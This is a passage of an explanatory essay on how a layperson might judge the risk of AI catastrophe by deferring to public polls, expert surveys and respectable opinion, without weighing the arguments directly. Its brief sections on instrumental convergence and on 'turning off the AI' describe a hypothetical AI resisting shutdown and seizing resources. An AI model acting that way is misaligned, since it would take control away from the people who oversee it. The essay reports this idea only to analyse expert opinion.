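Votes might reveal more, since voters can ask for something that would affect the risk. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. About a quarter said extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Perhaps most of that quarter didn't mean it, or they did but saw no candidate who would do anything about it.

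Actions reveal the most about people's beliefs when they require a sacrifice. The Anthropic researcher who resigned gave up a job in one of the world's richest industries. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, but had not resigned when he said so. A person trying to infer the mainstream view from these two men would have to decide whether Hubinger stayed because he was less worried or because he hoped to make the technology safer.

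### Respectable opinion in late 2026

For most of the last decade, a layperson looking for respectable opinion on AI catastrophe could have seen that heads of government and large companies rarely mentioned it. By the autumn of 2026, these leaders were constantly discussing it and disagreeing about it.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on America's top AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. President Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk and kept backing fast development. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon both wanted the federal government to act, so the usual political labels were little help to a layperson. In November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework for managing AI risks. When Amodei set out a plan for legislation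 that month, the White House adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

Two people could therefore both defer to respectable opinion and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who trusts the UN and the people who build the technology would think the danger is serious, while someone who trusts the elected government would think it is exaggerated.

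Whether the executives' warnings deserve extra weight depends on their motives. A company that asks for limits on its own product seems to be speaking against its interest, which would make it more believable. If Sacks's accusation is true, the company is not speaking against its interest, because established companies can often afford rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. To decide between these readings, a layperson would still have to assess an argument, though one about business and regulation may be easier to assess than one about machine intelligence.

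Some of these statements are also less relevant to the size of the risk than they seem. A law can both favour big companies and reduce a real danger, so Sacks could be right about Amodei's plan even if catastrophe were likely. Someone can want a global framework for AI because of fraud, unemployment or autonomous weapons, without expecting human extinction. Of the statements above, only the executives' warnings and Trump's dismissal are directly about whether AI might destroy humanity.

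### A Muslim in Rabat, a Catholic in Kraków

Religion is a hard case for anyone who follows the majority. Someone who declines to assess theological arguments and adopts the majority view will be a Muslim in Morocco and a Catholic in Poland. Catholics believe that Jesus was the son of God and Muslims deny it, so the rule produces a false belief in at least one of the two countries. Alexander stopped trusting his judgement of ancient history because he had found contradictory theories equally convincing, and by that standard nobody should trust the majority on religion either.

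This doesn't discredit majorities on every subject. Most Moroccans and most Poles also believe that the Earth is round and that smoking harms the lungs. A belief shared by very different societies is more likely to come from evidence than one that varies by country. Laypeople can therefore test the rule on any question by asking what they would believe if they had grown up in another country and followed it there. On AI, they might well have picked up a different attitude in Seoul than in Rome.

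The comparison with religion is imperfect because people in different countries may be reacting to different circumstances. In the Gallup study, negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested that people who already live with a lot of stress may carry some of it over to AI. That would explain their answers, but it wouldn't make them better evidence of how dangerous AI is.

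A more careful follower of the mainstream might consider opinion worldwide, not just in their own country, and treat a question as open when societies with similar access to the evidence disagree. This would stop the person in Rabat from becoming a Muslim just because the neighbours are. Most people are religious, but no single religion includes a majority of humanity. However, this rule is much harder to use. It requires people who hoped to avoid relying on their own judgement to find out what foreigners think, decide which societies have good access to the evidence, and decide whether to count a billion people who have barely heard of the question.

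World opinion of AI is also hard to read. In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published surveys of 37 countries within a week of each other. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality, with concern especially widespread in high-income countries. Both can be right, since a person can enjoy using AI and expect it to put people out of work. But these findings are about ordinary life with AI, so a layperson could only guess from them what the world thinks about AI catastrophe.

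## Falling back on surveys of experts

The archaeologists whom Alexander trusts about the Bronze Age mostly agree with one another, but AI researchers don't agree about catastrophe. A layperson who wants to defer to them therefore has to find a survey and adopt something like its typical answer, and the surveys' results differ. The typical answer is a 5% chance of catastrophe in one survey and 25% in another, while in a third hardly anyone names catastrophe as their main worry about AI.

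### Four surveys

The research organisation AI Impacts has run the best-known survey four times since 2016. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues ask people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals what they expect from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the *FAQ* about its methods lists the results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have appeared since. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 answers as its benchmark for what researchers think.

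A team at University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in summer 2024, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), that asked researchers to describe their greatest worry in their own words. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a much smaller group about their beliefs and how well they knew the arguments. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something about as bad, polled the people coming to it, mostly leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields.

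| Survey | Who answered | When | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | October 2023 | 15% | Probability that AI will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers in an online repository | June and July 2024 | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
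| Field | 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students | Paper dated January 2025 | 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| Summit attendees | 59 people working on existential risk | February 2026 | Not given | Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The summit question didn't mention AI, so a respondent could count nuclear war or an engineered plague. The 59 are also only the attendees who let the organisers publish their answers.

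The two large surveys are now old for such a fast-moving subject. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer one, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But a researcher could hold that view about policy whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 50%, and could hold it out of concern about unemployment.

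### Five per cent, or sixteen

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of its question about extinction. About half gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Roughly a quarter gave the probability of this happening within 100 years, also with a median of 5%. The rest gave the probability that it would happen because people were unable to control advanced AI systems, with a median of 10%.

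The 10% is odd because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more probable than an AI catastrophe from any cause. The same inconsistency appeared in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the event easier to imagine, so people give it a higher probability. AI Impacts acknowledges that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across different wordings of a question, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

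Even for a single wording of the question, a layperson has to choose between a median of 5% and a mean three times as high. The two differ because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, close to the real figures. If the last researcher had answered 20% instead of 80%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would fall to 10.3%.

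Journalists reported the median, 5%, which better describes a typical researcher but isn't obviously the better number to adopt. A layperson who has no idea which of the ten researchers to trust, and gives each an equal chance of having the right estimate, should end up at the mean. A layperson who suspects that people who write 80% are careless or want attention has a reason to prefer the median, but someone could just as well suspect the people who write zero.

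Many laypeople will ask a chatbot before they look for a survey. For the November paper, 241 language models from 33 developers answered the first version of the question. The answer in the paper's title, 10%, falls between the researchers' median and their mean. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates. The similarity does little to confirm the survey's results, because language models learn from what people have written, including a good deal about this survey.

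### One worry per person

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in the media and in policy. They and AI Impacts asked respondents for different things, so the 3% does not necessarily contradict AI Impacts' 5%.

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe and a 95% chance that criminals will use it to do serious harm within five years. She would answer "5%" if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of catastrophe, and "criminals" if the UCL team asked what worried her most. If every researcher were like her, the median in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%, and nobody in the UCL survey would name existential risk as their biggest worry. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about the house, since damp and the mortgage are more pressing, but most of them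 have fire insurance.

Many researchers seem to combine these views. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey considered disinformation and deepfakes especially threatening, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

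This helps explain another of the UCL team's findings, that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey from 2023. A person who expects AI to cure diseases and sees a 5% chance of disaster might well choose "balanced". The UCL team cites another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier account of the UCL team's survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that researchers thought it more important for society to debate the risks of AI than its benefits.

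The 3% also depends on how the team sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. "Alignment and control", which covers worries about whether AI systems will act on human values, has 4.0%. Smaller categories include advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with the 3%, these categories cover somewhere between 4% and 12% of answers, depending on how much they overlap, since one answer could go into as many as three. The largest category, malicious use, has 10.6%. On a generous count, worries related to AI catastrophe might be nearly as common as worries about malicious use, though a vague fear about safety needn't be a fear of catastrophe.

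Still, some of the researchers who named another worry rejected the idea of catastrophe rather than just ranking it lower. One, whose answer the team filed under malicious use, wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". The half of respondents who thought AGI inevitable were about five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment as the quarter who disagreed, but even among them, only 5% did.

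The two answers are consistent, but a person who gives both may not have thought very hard about the first. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and it is difficult to see how fake news could do comparable harm. Perhaps worry depends more on how soon a danger will arrive and whether one can do anything about it. The researchers may also have been thinking mostly of disempowerment that leaves everyone alive. Or perhaps many of them wrote 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". If so, a layperson who adopts the number is taking it more seriously than the experts did.

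### Why Dietterich did not answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit.

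Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had ignored her invitation, as she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She suspected that people who got less email, or who strongly wanted to be heard, were more likely to reply. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Critics also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from organisations that promote effective altruism.

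O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that researchers should not be asked for probabilities as if they had privileged access to the future, because this hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the answers to the team's own UCL survey were valuable for what they revealed about current perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. The survey therefore does not give a layperson a credence to adopt, and its designers would presumably say that it shouldn't.

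AI Impacts answers most of the complaints about bias in detail. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The organisation paid respondents, typically $50, so that people without strong opinions would have a reason to reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction appeared even as an example. Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any funder.

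Dietterich's point about assumptions applies less to the headline figure than to other parts of the survey. The first version of the extinction question refers only to "future AI advances", so a researcher who thinks nobody will ever build such a machine can give a low number for that reason.

The worry about who replied is harder to dismiss. If 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited answered, and half of those gave 5% or more, the share of all invited researchers who would do so could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the other 85% think. The evidence that the true share is near the middle is indirect. For example, women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities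 of catastrophe. Neither gap is big enough to move the median much.

The best of these checks uses a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. The median was also 5% among those who answered "a little" or "very little", which means that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. People with a passion for the subject can't have produced the result if it stays the same without them. But this defence relies on the answers of people who have barely considered the question, which is a problem for a layperson who had hoped to borrow the opinion of someone who had considered it.

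AI Impacts also discusses whether people who answer 5% might have a much smaller probability in mind, since the estimates of the 912 graduates collapsed when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format. It replies that a person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It also says that nobody seems to have replicated the collapse, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject don't give lower numbers than the rest. The first reply deals well with rounding, but it doesn't cover a respondent who has no definite number in mind and uses 5% as a polite way of saying "small".

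AI Impacts criticises UCL's survey in turn, and thinks its own methods are better in most respects. It gives UCL's response rate as 4%, while UCL gives 7.6%. Both figures are correct, but they count different groups. UCL invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) began the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 (4.3%) gave answers that the team analysed. AI Impacts' own rate of 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so the fair comparison is with the 7.6%, which makes its rate about twice UCL's rather than nearly four times. UCL offered no payment, and the team acknowledges that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical.

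Neither side has shown that the other's result is false. Asking for a probability of extinction encourages respondents to take extinction seriously, while letting them name only one worry hides whatever they would have put second. None of these objections seems to affect Grace's most modest claim for her survey, which is that some people who work on AI are worried about existential risk. People used to say that none were, which would have given the public a strong reason to relax if true, but thousands of researchers have now given answers incompatible with that.

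### Who knows the argument?

To find out why experts disagree, Field tested whether they knew the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and asked the 111 who replied to rate their familiarity with several ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would try to stay switched on and acquire resources, which is a step in the main argument for catastrophe. A person who has never come across this idea may be unable to say why a machine built to do something harmless would resist anyone.

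According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. His detailed results suggest that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In those results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. Among academics, 70% were unfamiliar with it. The term is jargon, and some of these people may have known the idea without its name. But a third of all respondents were also unfamiliar with "the AI alignment problem", one of the most basic concepts in the subject.

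The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such concepts. Field takes this as a sign that explaining the concepts better would help. But people who find the whole topic implausible may not bother to learn its vocabulary, just as people who don't believe in astrology seldom know what a trine is. Either explanation would produce the same correlation. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each group could say the other lacked relevant knowledge.

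Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks. At least 21% must have agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position. The 78% therefore includes people who are not alarmed. A layperson who relies on that figure learns that the subject deserves some attention from specialists, but learns very little about how likely a catastrophe is.

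### Trammell's filter

If most AI researchers have hardly considered the arguments, a layperson might prefer to ask people who have. The summit attendees have considered them for years, and their median estimate was 25%. The economist Philip Trammell explained the problem with this approach in his essay "But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?".

Trammell imagines people hearing the case for some unusual claim in stages. How convincing each stage seems to a given person depends partly on how good the argument is and partly on chance. People who find a stage unconvincing stop listening. After several stages, most of those still listening believe the claim. This can happen even if most people would reject the claim if they heard the whole case.

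Suppose the case has five stages, each of which convinces 80% of the people who hear it, and 1,000 people hear the first:

| Stage | People who hear it | People it convinces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 |

Of the 410 people who have heard the entire case, 80% believe it. But if all 1,000 had stayed to the end, and each needed to accept every stage, only 328 would have believed it, or 33%. A layperson who surveyed only "people who have really studied the question" would therefore find 80% support for the case, even though about two-thirds of the full group would disbelieve it after a compulsory course.

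The believers are likely to become very confident, because the sceptics left at different points. One sceptic rejected stage 2 and another rejected stage 4, and at each of those stages four out of five listeners saw nothing wrong. So most people who have considered any particular sceptic's reason think it is mistaken. This can happen even if the believers are neither stupid nor dishonest. Trammell's examples of claims that might attract such a following are that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and that Sikhism is true.

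Something like this probably applies to the summit. People who find the case for AI catastrophe weak, or who think powerful AI is a century away, have little reason to make a career of preventing it. One critic of the poll added that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a certain set of ideas. The organisers agree that the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that the risks deserve attention. The Harvard audience, whose median was 50% before the event began, shows how much selection might matter. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from AI Impacts' survey, and they attribute the gap between that survey's 5% and the audience's 50% partly to selection, though they had also changed the wording slightly and two more years of AI progress had passed.

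A true claim that takes a long and difficult argument to support would lose listeners in the same way, so the filter doesn't show that the believers are wrong. Nearly everyone who finishes a physics degree believes in quantum mechanics, and many people who would have found it absurd dropped physics at school. Outsiders are reassured because physics produces lasers and correct predictions, which they can check without following the mathematics. They have no similar way to check the case for AI catastrophe, because the event it predicts has not happened. An outsider who sees a small group of convinced experts therefore can't easily tell whether they understood something difficult or reached stage 5 by chance.

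AI Impacts has some evidence about how strong the selection effect is among ordinary researchers. Those who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of catastrophe than those who had given it less. If a little study convinced people of the risk, or drove away those it didn't convince, the gap should have been bigger. The large difference appears only between AI researchers in general and people who work on existential risk, the group in which one would expect both the strongest selection and the most knowledge.

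To separate the two, someone would have to choose researchers at random, pay them to study the best arguments on both sides for several weeks, and ask for their estimates before and after. The closest attempts, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and its later project with 22 participants, kept sceptics in the discussion to the end but barely changed their minds. This result counts equally against the idea that anyone who engages with the arguments will accept them and the idea that worried people would calm down if they listened to the sceptics.

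### Whose answers count

A layperson who declines to assess the arguments still has to decide who counts as an expert. AI researchers know how the systems work, but they can build one without having any view on whether its successors will seek power, and many of those surveyed had hardly thought about it. Safety specialists have thought about it, but they may have entered the field because they were already convinced of the risk. Margaret Mitchell would include people who study the ethics of AI, many of whom think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Someone who cares most about a record of good forecasts would choose the superforecasters, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was below 1%.

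Combining the groups only moves the choice to the weights. Suppose a layperson considers just two groups, ordinary researchers at 5% and summit attendees at 25%, and gives the second group a weight w between 0 and 1. The combined credence is:

5% × (1 − w) + 25% × w

The combined estimate is 7% with w at 0.1, 15% with equal weights, and 23% with w at 0.9. Someone who thinks the specialists hold their views because the arguments are good should set w high, and someone who thinks Trammell's filter explains those views should set it low. A layperson who has declined to assess the arguments will find it hard to choose between these with any confidence, because it would help to know whether the arguments are good.

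## Whether the fallback leans towards dismissal or alarm

The choice between fallbacks would matter less if they all pushed people the same way. They might all lead to dismissal, which here means treating AI catastrophe as not worth considering, or to alarm, which means treating it as a reason to act now. In late 2026 they disagree:

| Fallback | View of AI catastrophe in late 2026 | How firmly a person can hold it |
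|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | Whatever the person started with; 0.1% and 10% are both defensible | Weakly, since rewording the question can change the number enormously |
| No opinion | None; the person does what habit, custom and colleagues suggest | Firmly, until a decision depends on a number |
| Things continuing as they are | Unlikely, although fast progress in AI may continue too | Firmly for next year, weakly for 2050 |
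| What most people seem to think | A real worry to an American who reads polls, perhaps a joke to one who listens to friends | Fairly firmly on whether to worry, hardly at all on how much |
| Surveys of experts | 5% to 25%, depending on the experts, or below 1% going by superforecasters | Firmly that the risk isn't zero, weakly on the figure |

Only the presumption that things will continue as they are leans clearly towards dismissal. The expert surveys lean towards alarm, since even a 1% chance is high for an event that might kill everyone. A person who follows respectable opinion would have dismissed the risk ten years ago but might well be alarmed today, because the perceived mainstream view has changed.

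Declining to assess arguments could still tilt people towards dismissal or alarm, whichever fallback they use. There are two opposed claims about which way it tilts them.

### If only arguments support it

One claim is that declining to assess the arguments favours dismissal. AI catastrophe is an unfamiliar idea supported only by arguments, so a person who sets them aside has no reason left to believe it. That person will still expect next year to be like this one, because people expect that without needing an argument.

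The idea that AI could escape human control was unfamiliar for a long time, but it is becoming less so. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described it as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. If laypeople who decline to assess the arguments dismiss the risk only because the idea is new, that tendency should be weakening.

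The idea probably also has support besides arguments. A person can learn that AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% without hearing any of their reasons. Someone who strictly declines to assess arguments may object that the researchers got their numbers from arguments, so anyone who adopts the 5% is relying on those arguments indirectly. But the same is true of most things people believe on authority, including what Alexander believes about the Bronze Age.

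The biggest problem with the claim is that it removes arguments from only one side. Field asked AI experts whether "we can always just turn off the AI" if it behaves badly. Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check), 41% agreed, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept. Many laypeople would agree too. But this is itself a technical argument, because the usual reply is that a capable system might stop people from turning it off. People who distrust their judgement of the case for catastrophe, but accept that we can always turn the AI off, have set aside only half of the debate. If they set aside both halves, they would be back at their prior probability of catastrophe, which might be 0.1% or 10%.

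In practice, people probably decline to assess alarming arguments more often than reassuring ones. Reassuring arguments seldom sound weird, so a person who follows Alexander's advice to resist weird beliefs will accept more reassuring arguments than alarming ones. The claim that the fallback leans towards dismissal may therefore describe how people behave, even though consistently declining to assess both kinds of argument would not have this effect.

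### Fear without an argument

The opposite claim is that people who decline to assess the arguments will end up more worried than the evidence justifies. People can feel afraid without an argument, films and headlines give them plenty to fear, and they overstate small probabilities when a pollster asks for a percentage.

People can fear something without having reasoned about it, and there seems to be a general unease about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in every one, although the wording made a difference and many people chose a middle answer if there was one. An American who had never heard an argument about AI would probably pick up some of this mood.

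People can be uneasy about AI without fearing catastrophe, though. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. On a five-point scale, 48.6% gave AI's risk to society one of the top two ratings, but only 24.1% rated the risk to themselves that high. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so at least half of those who saw a high risk to society were presumably thinking either of a different harm, such as other people losing their jobs, or of a disaster after their own death.

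Films can make people worry about real dangers. After *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about sudden climate disaster, came out in 2004, the researcher Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen it were more worried about climate change than those who had not, though some of them may have watched it because they were already worried. Films can also make a danger seem silly, so someone who hears a scientist warn about AI and thinks of *The Terminator* may take the scientist less seriously.

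The point about percentages has better evidence. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study in which Americans estimated how many people die each year from 41 causes. Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones, such as strokes. Those who first learned the number of deaths from car accidents gave higher estimates than those who first learned the much smaller number from electrocution. The public's percentages for AI could easily be too high for similar reasons, and the 912 graduates' estimate fell sharply when the question changed.

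But people can give a pollster a high number without being alarmed. If the form of the question produced the number, the person may forget it as soon as the interview ends. Half of the Americans Rethink Priorities polled in 2023 answered 15% or more, and presumably few of them made major changes to their lives because of it.

People can also make the opposite mistake and act as if a rare risk were smaller than it is. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who read a description of a gamble tended to choose as if its rare outcome were more likely than it was. People who learned the odds by trying the gamble repeatedly tended to choose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was, partly because many had hardly ever seen it happen. Everyone's experience with AI is like the second group's, since people have used computers for decades without a catastrophe. The same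 person could therefore overstate the risk on a questionnaire and ignore it in daily life.

### Whether people who know least worry most

In the survey by Eom and colleagues, people with different levels of education were about equally likely to see a high risk to society from AI. If education is a guide to how much people know about AI, this is some evidence that declining to assess arguments does not tilt people towards alarm or dismissal. The share who saw a high risk was 48.3% among people with no education beyond high school, 49.2% among those with some college, and 48.1% among those with a four-year degree. The share who saw large benefits rose with education, from 20.8% to 26.2% and then 27.8%.

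Education is a poor proxy for knowledge of AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) measured AI literacy and found that Americans with low literacy were less hopeful than those with high literacy, though they named similar fears, such as fewer jobs and biased systems. However, people in occupations that need extensive training were also less hopeful than others. So it isn't clear how hope depends on knowledge, but fear seems to vary little with it.

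A comparison of scientists with the public gives much the same picture. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by the risks and benefits they saw in AI. O’Donovan and colleagues quote the shares:

| Group | Risks seen | Benefits seen | Public | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | High | Low | 25.3% | 9.5% |
| Ambivalent | High | High | 21.2% | 40.9% |
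| Positive | Low | High | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| Ambiguous | Middling | Middling | 45.9% | 28.8% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 3.1% | 0.2% |

The labels are easy to misread. People labelled "sceptical" doubt that AI is a good thing, so they are among the most worried. Someone who dismisses the dangers of AI would be labelled "positive" or "indifferent". People labelled "ambiguous" gave middling answers about both risks and benefits, which may mean they have a moderate view or hardly any view at all.

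The sceptical and ambivalent groups, which both saw high risks, together made up 46.5% of the public and 50.4% of the scientists. The public and the scientists differed far more on benefits, which 25.6% of the public and 61.5% of the scientists saw as high. The scientists may see more benefits because they know more, or because they have chosen to spend their careers on AI. The answers date from spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and the questions were about such things as jobs, inequality and personal liberties, so the results don't show what either group thinks about extinction.

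The evidence about worry over catastrophe in particular is more limited and leans a little towards dismissal. Among Field's experts, 41% of those less familiar with instrumental convergence thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 29% of those who knew it better. Newcomers at the Harvard event raised their estimates after hearing the arguments. But both groups were small and far from representative.

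People also don't seem to relax as they get used to AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Their views did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, although AI became much more common in daily life. A person who uses AI but ignores every argument about it may therefore stay uneasy without ever expecting a catastrophe.

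### Three kinds of worry

Surveys about "worry" mix up how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is with how high they rank it among other problems and what they want governments or companies to do about AI. A person can lean towards alarm on one of these and towards dismissal on another.

Whether a layperson leans towards dismissal or alarm can depend on which question a pollster asks. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. Someone in his position could find the idea of extinction absurd and still want the government to slow AI down. A retired teacher might put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, care more about her grandchildren's rent, and oppose any slowdown because she fears China would take the lead.

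The British survey mentioned earlier is a good test of priority, because it gave people no list to choose from. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, sorted the answers into categories with a language model, then checked its work by hand. The table sets their main results beside those from YouGov's list:

| Cause of extinction | Named unprompted, 2024 | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 |
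|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The 2024 figure for nuclear weapons includes other weapons of mass destruction, and YouGov's figure for cosmic events covers only meteors and asteroids. AI came last of these five causes both times, and on YouGov's list it was level with bees dying out. In an earlier survey that also gave people no list, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

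These rankings don't measure how likely people think each cause is. Nearly three times as many Britons named cosmic events as named AI, although published estimates put the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity this century at one in a million or less. Asteroids probably came to mind easily because most people have heard that one killed off the dinosaurs. People could also give only three answers, so naming one cause left less room for others. Voters for Reform, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often, and Elsey and Moss suggest this may be because they were much less likely to use one of their answers on climate change.

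The British survey is from 2024, and AI has been in the news a great deal since then. The nearest American equivalent is Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. In February 2026, 29% of Americans named government or politics, 20% immigration and 11% the economy in general. AI was not among these leading answers, but few people would name any cause of extinction when asked about the country's current problems.

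AI scores much higher on importance when people rate each item separately. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly everything scores high on such a scale, because people can call every item important. Even so, only about half gave promoting innovation the same rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

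On policy, Americans lean towards caution. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proven that advanced AI was safe. The institute has an interest in that result, but the other polls also found a preference for caution.

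Respondents can support a safety standard without giving anything up, and a person who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe can do so as easily as one who sees a 50% chance. Most of these polls are therefore consistent with the view that Americans who decline to assess the arguments have no settled credence and rarely think about AI catastrophe, but still want strict rules. Such people would seem alarmed to a company that wanted fewer rules, even though a campaigner who needed volunteers would find them dismissive.

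### What a credence implies for action

People can hold policy preferences without estimating how likely the danger is only until precautions become expensive. The graduates' estimate of 2% implied an expected loss of 160 million lives, while their estimate of 1 in 30 million implied about 270. Spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the first is about two million lives a year, which is more than road accidents kill worldwide, and the second is three or four a year.

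A person doesn't need to know exactly where the truth lies between these figures to decide about a particular precaution. Suppose that a government would pay $1 million to save a life, and that a research programme costing $10 billion would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. The programme is worth its cost if the credence p satisfies:

p × 0.1 × 8 billion × $1 million > $10 billion

This is true of any credence above 1 in 80,000. A worldwide halt to AI development that had the same effect but cost $10 trillion would be worth its cost only at credences above 1 in 80, or 1.25%. The graduates' 2% would justify both the research and the halt, the superforecasters' 0.38% would justify only the research, and 1 in 30 million would justify neither.

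For cheap precautions, it hardly matters whether a fallback leans towards dismissal or alarm. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both pay for the research. They disagree about expensive measures, which cause most of the political conflict.

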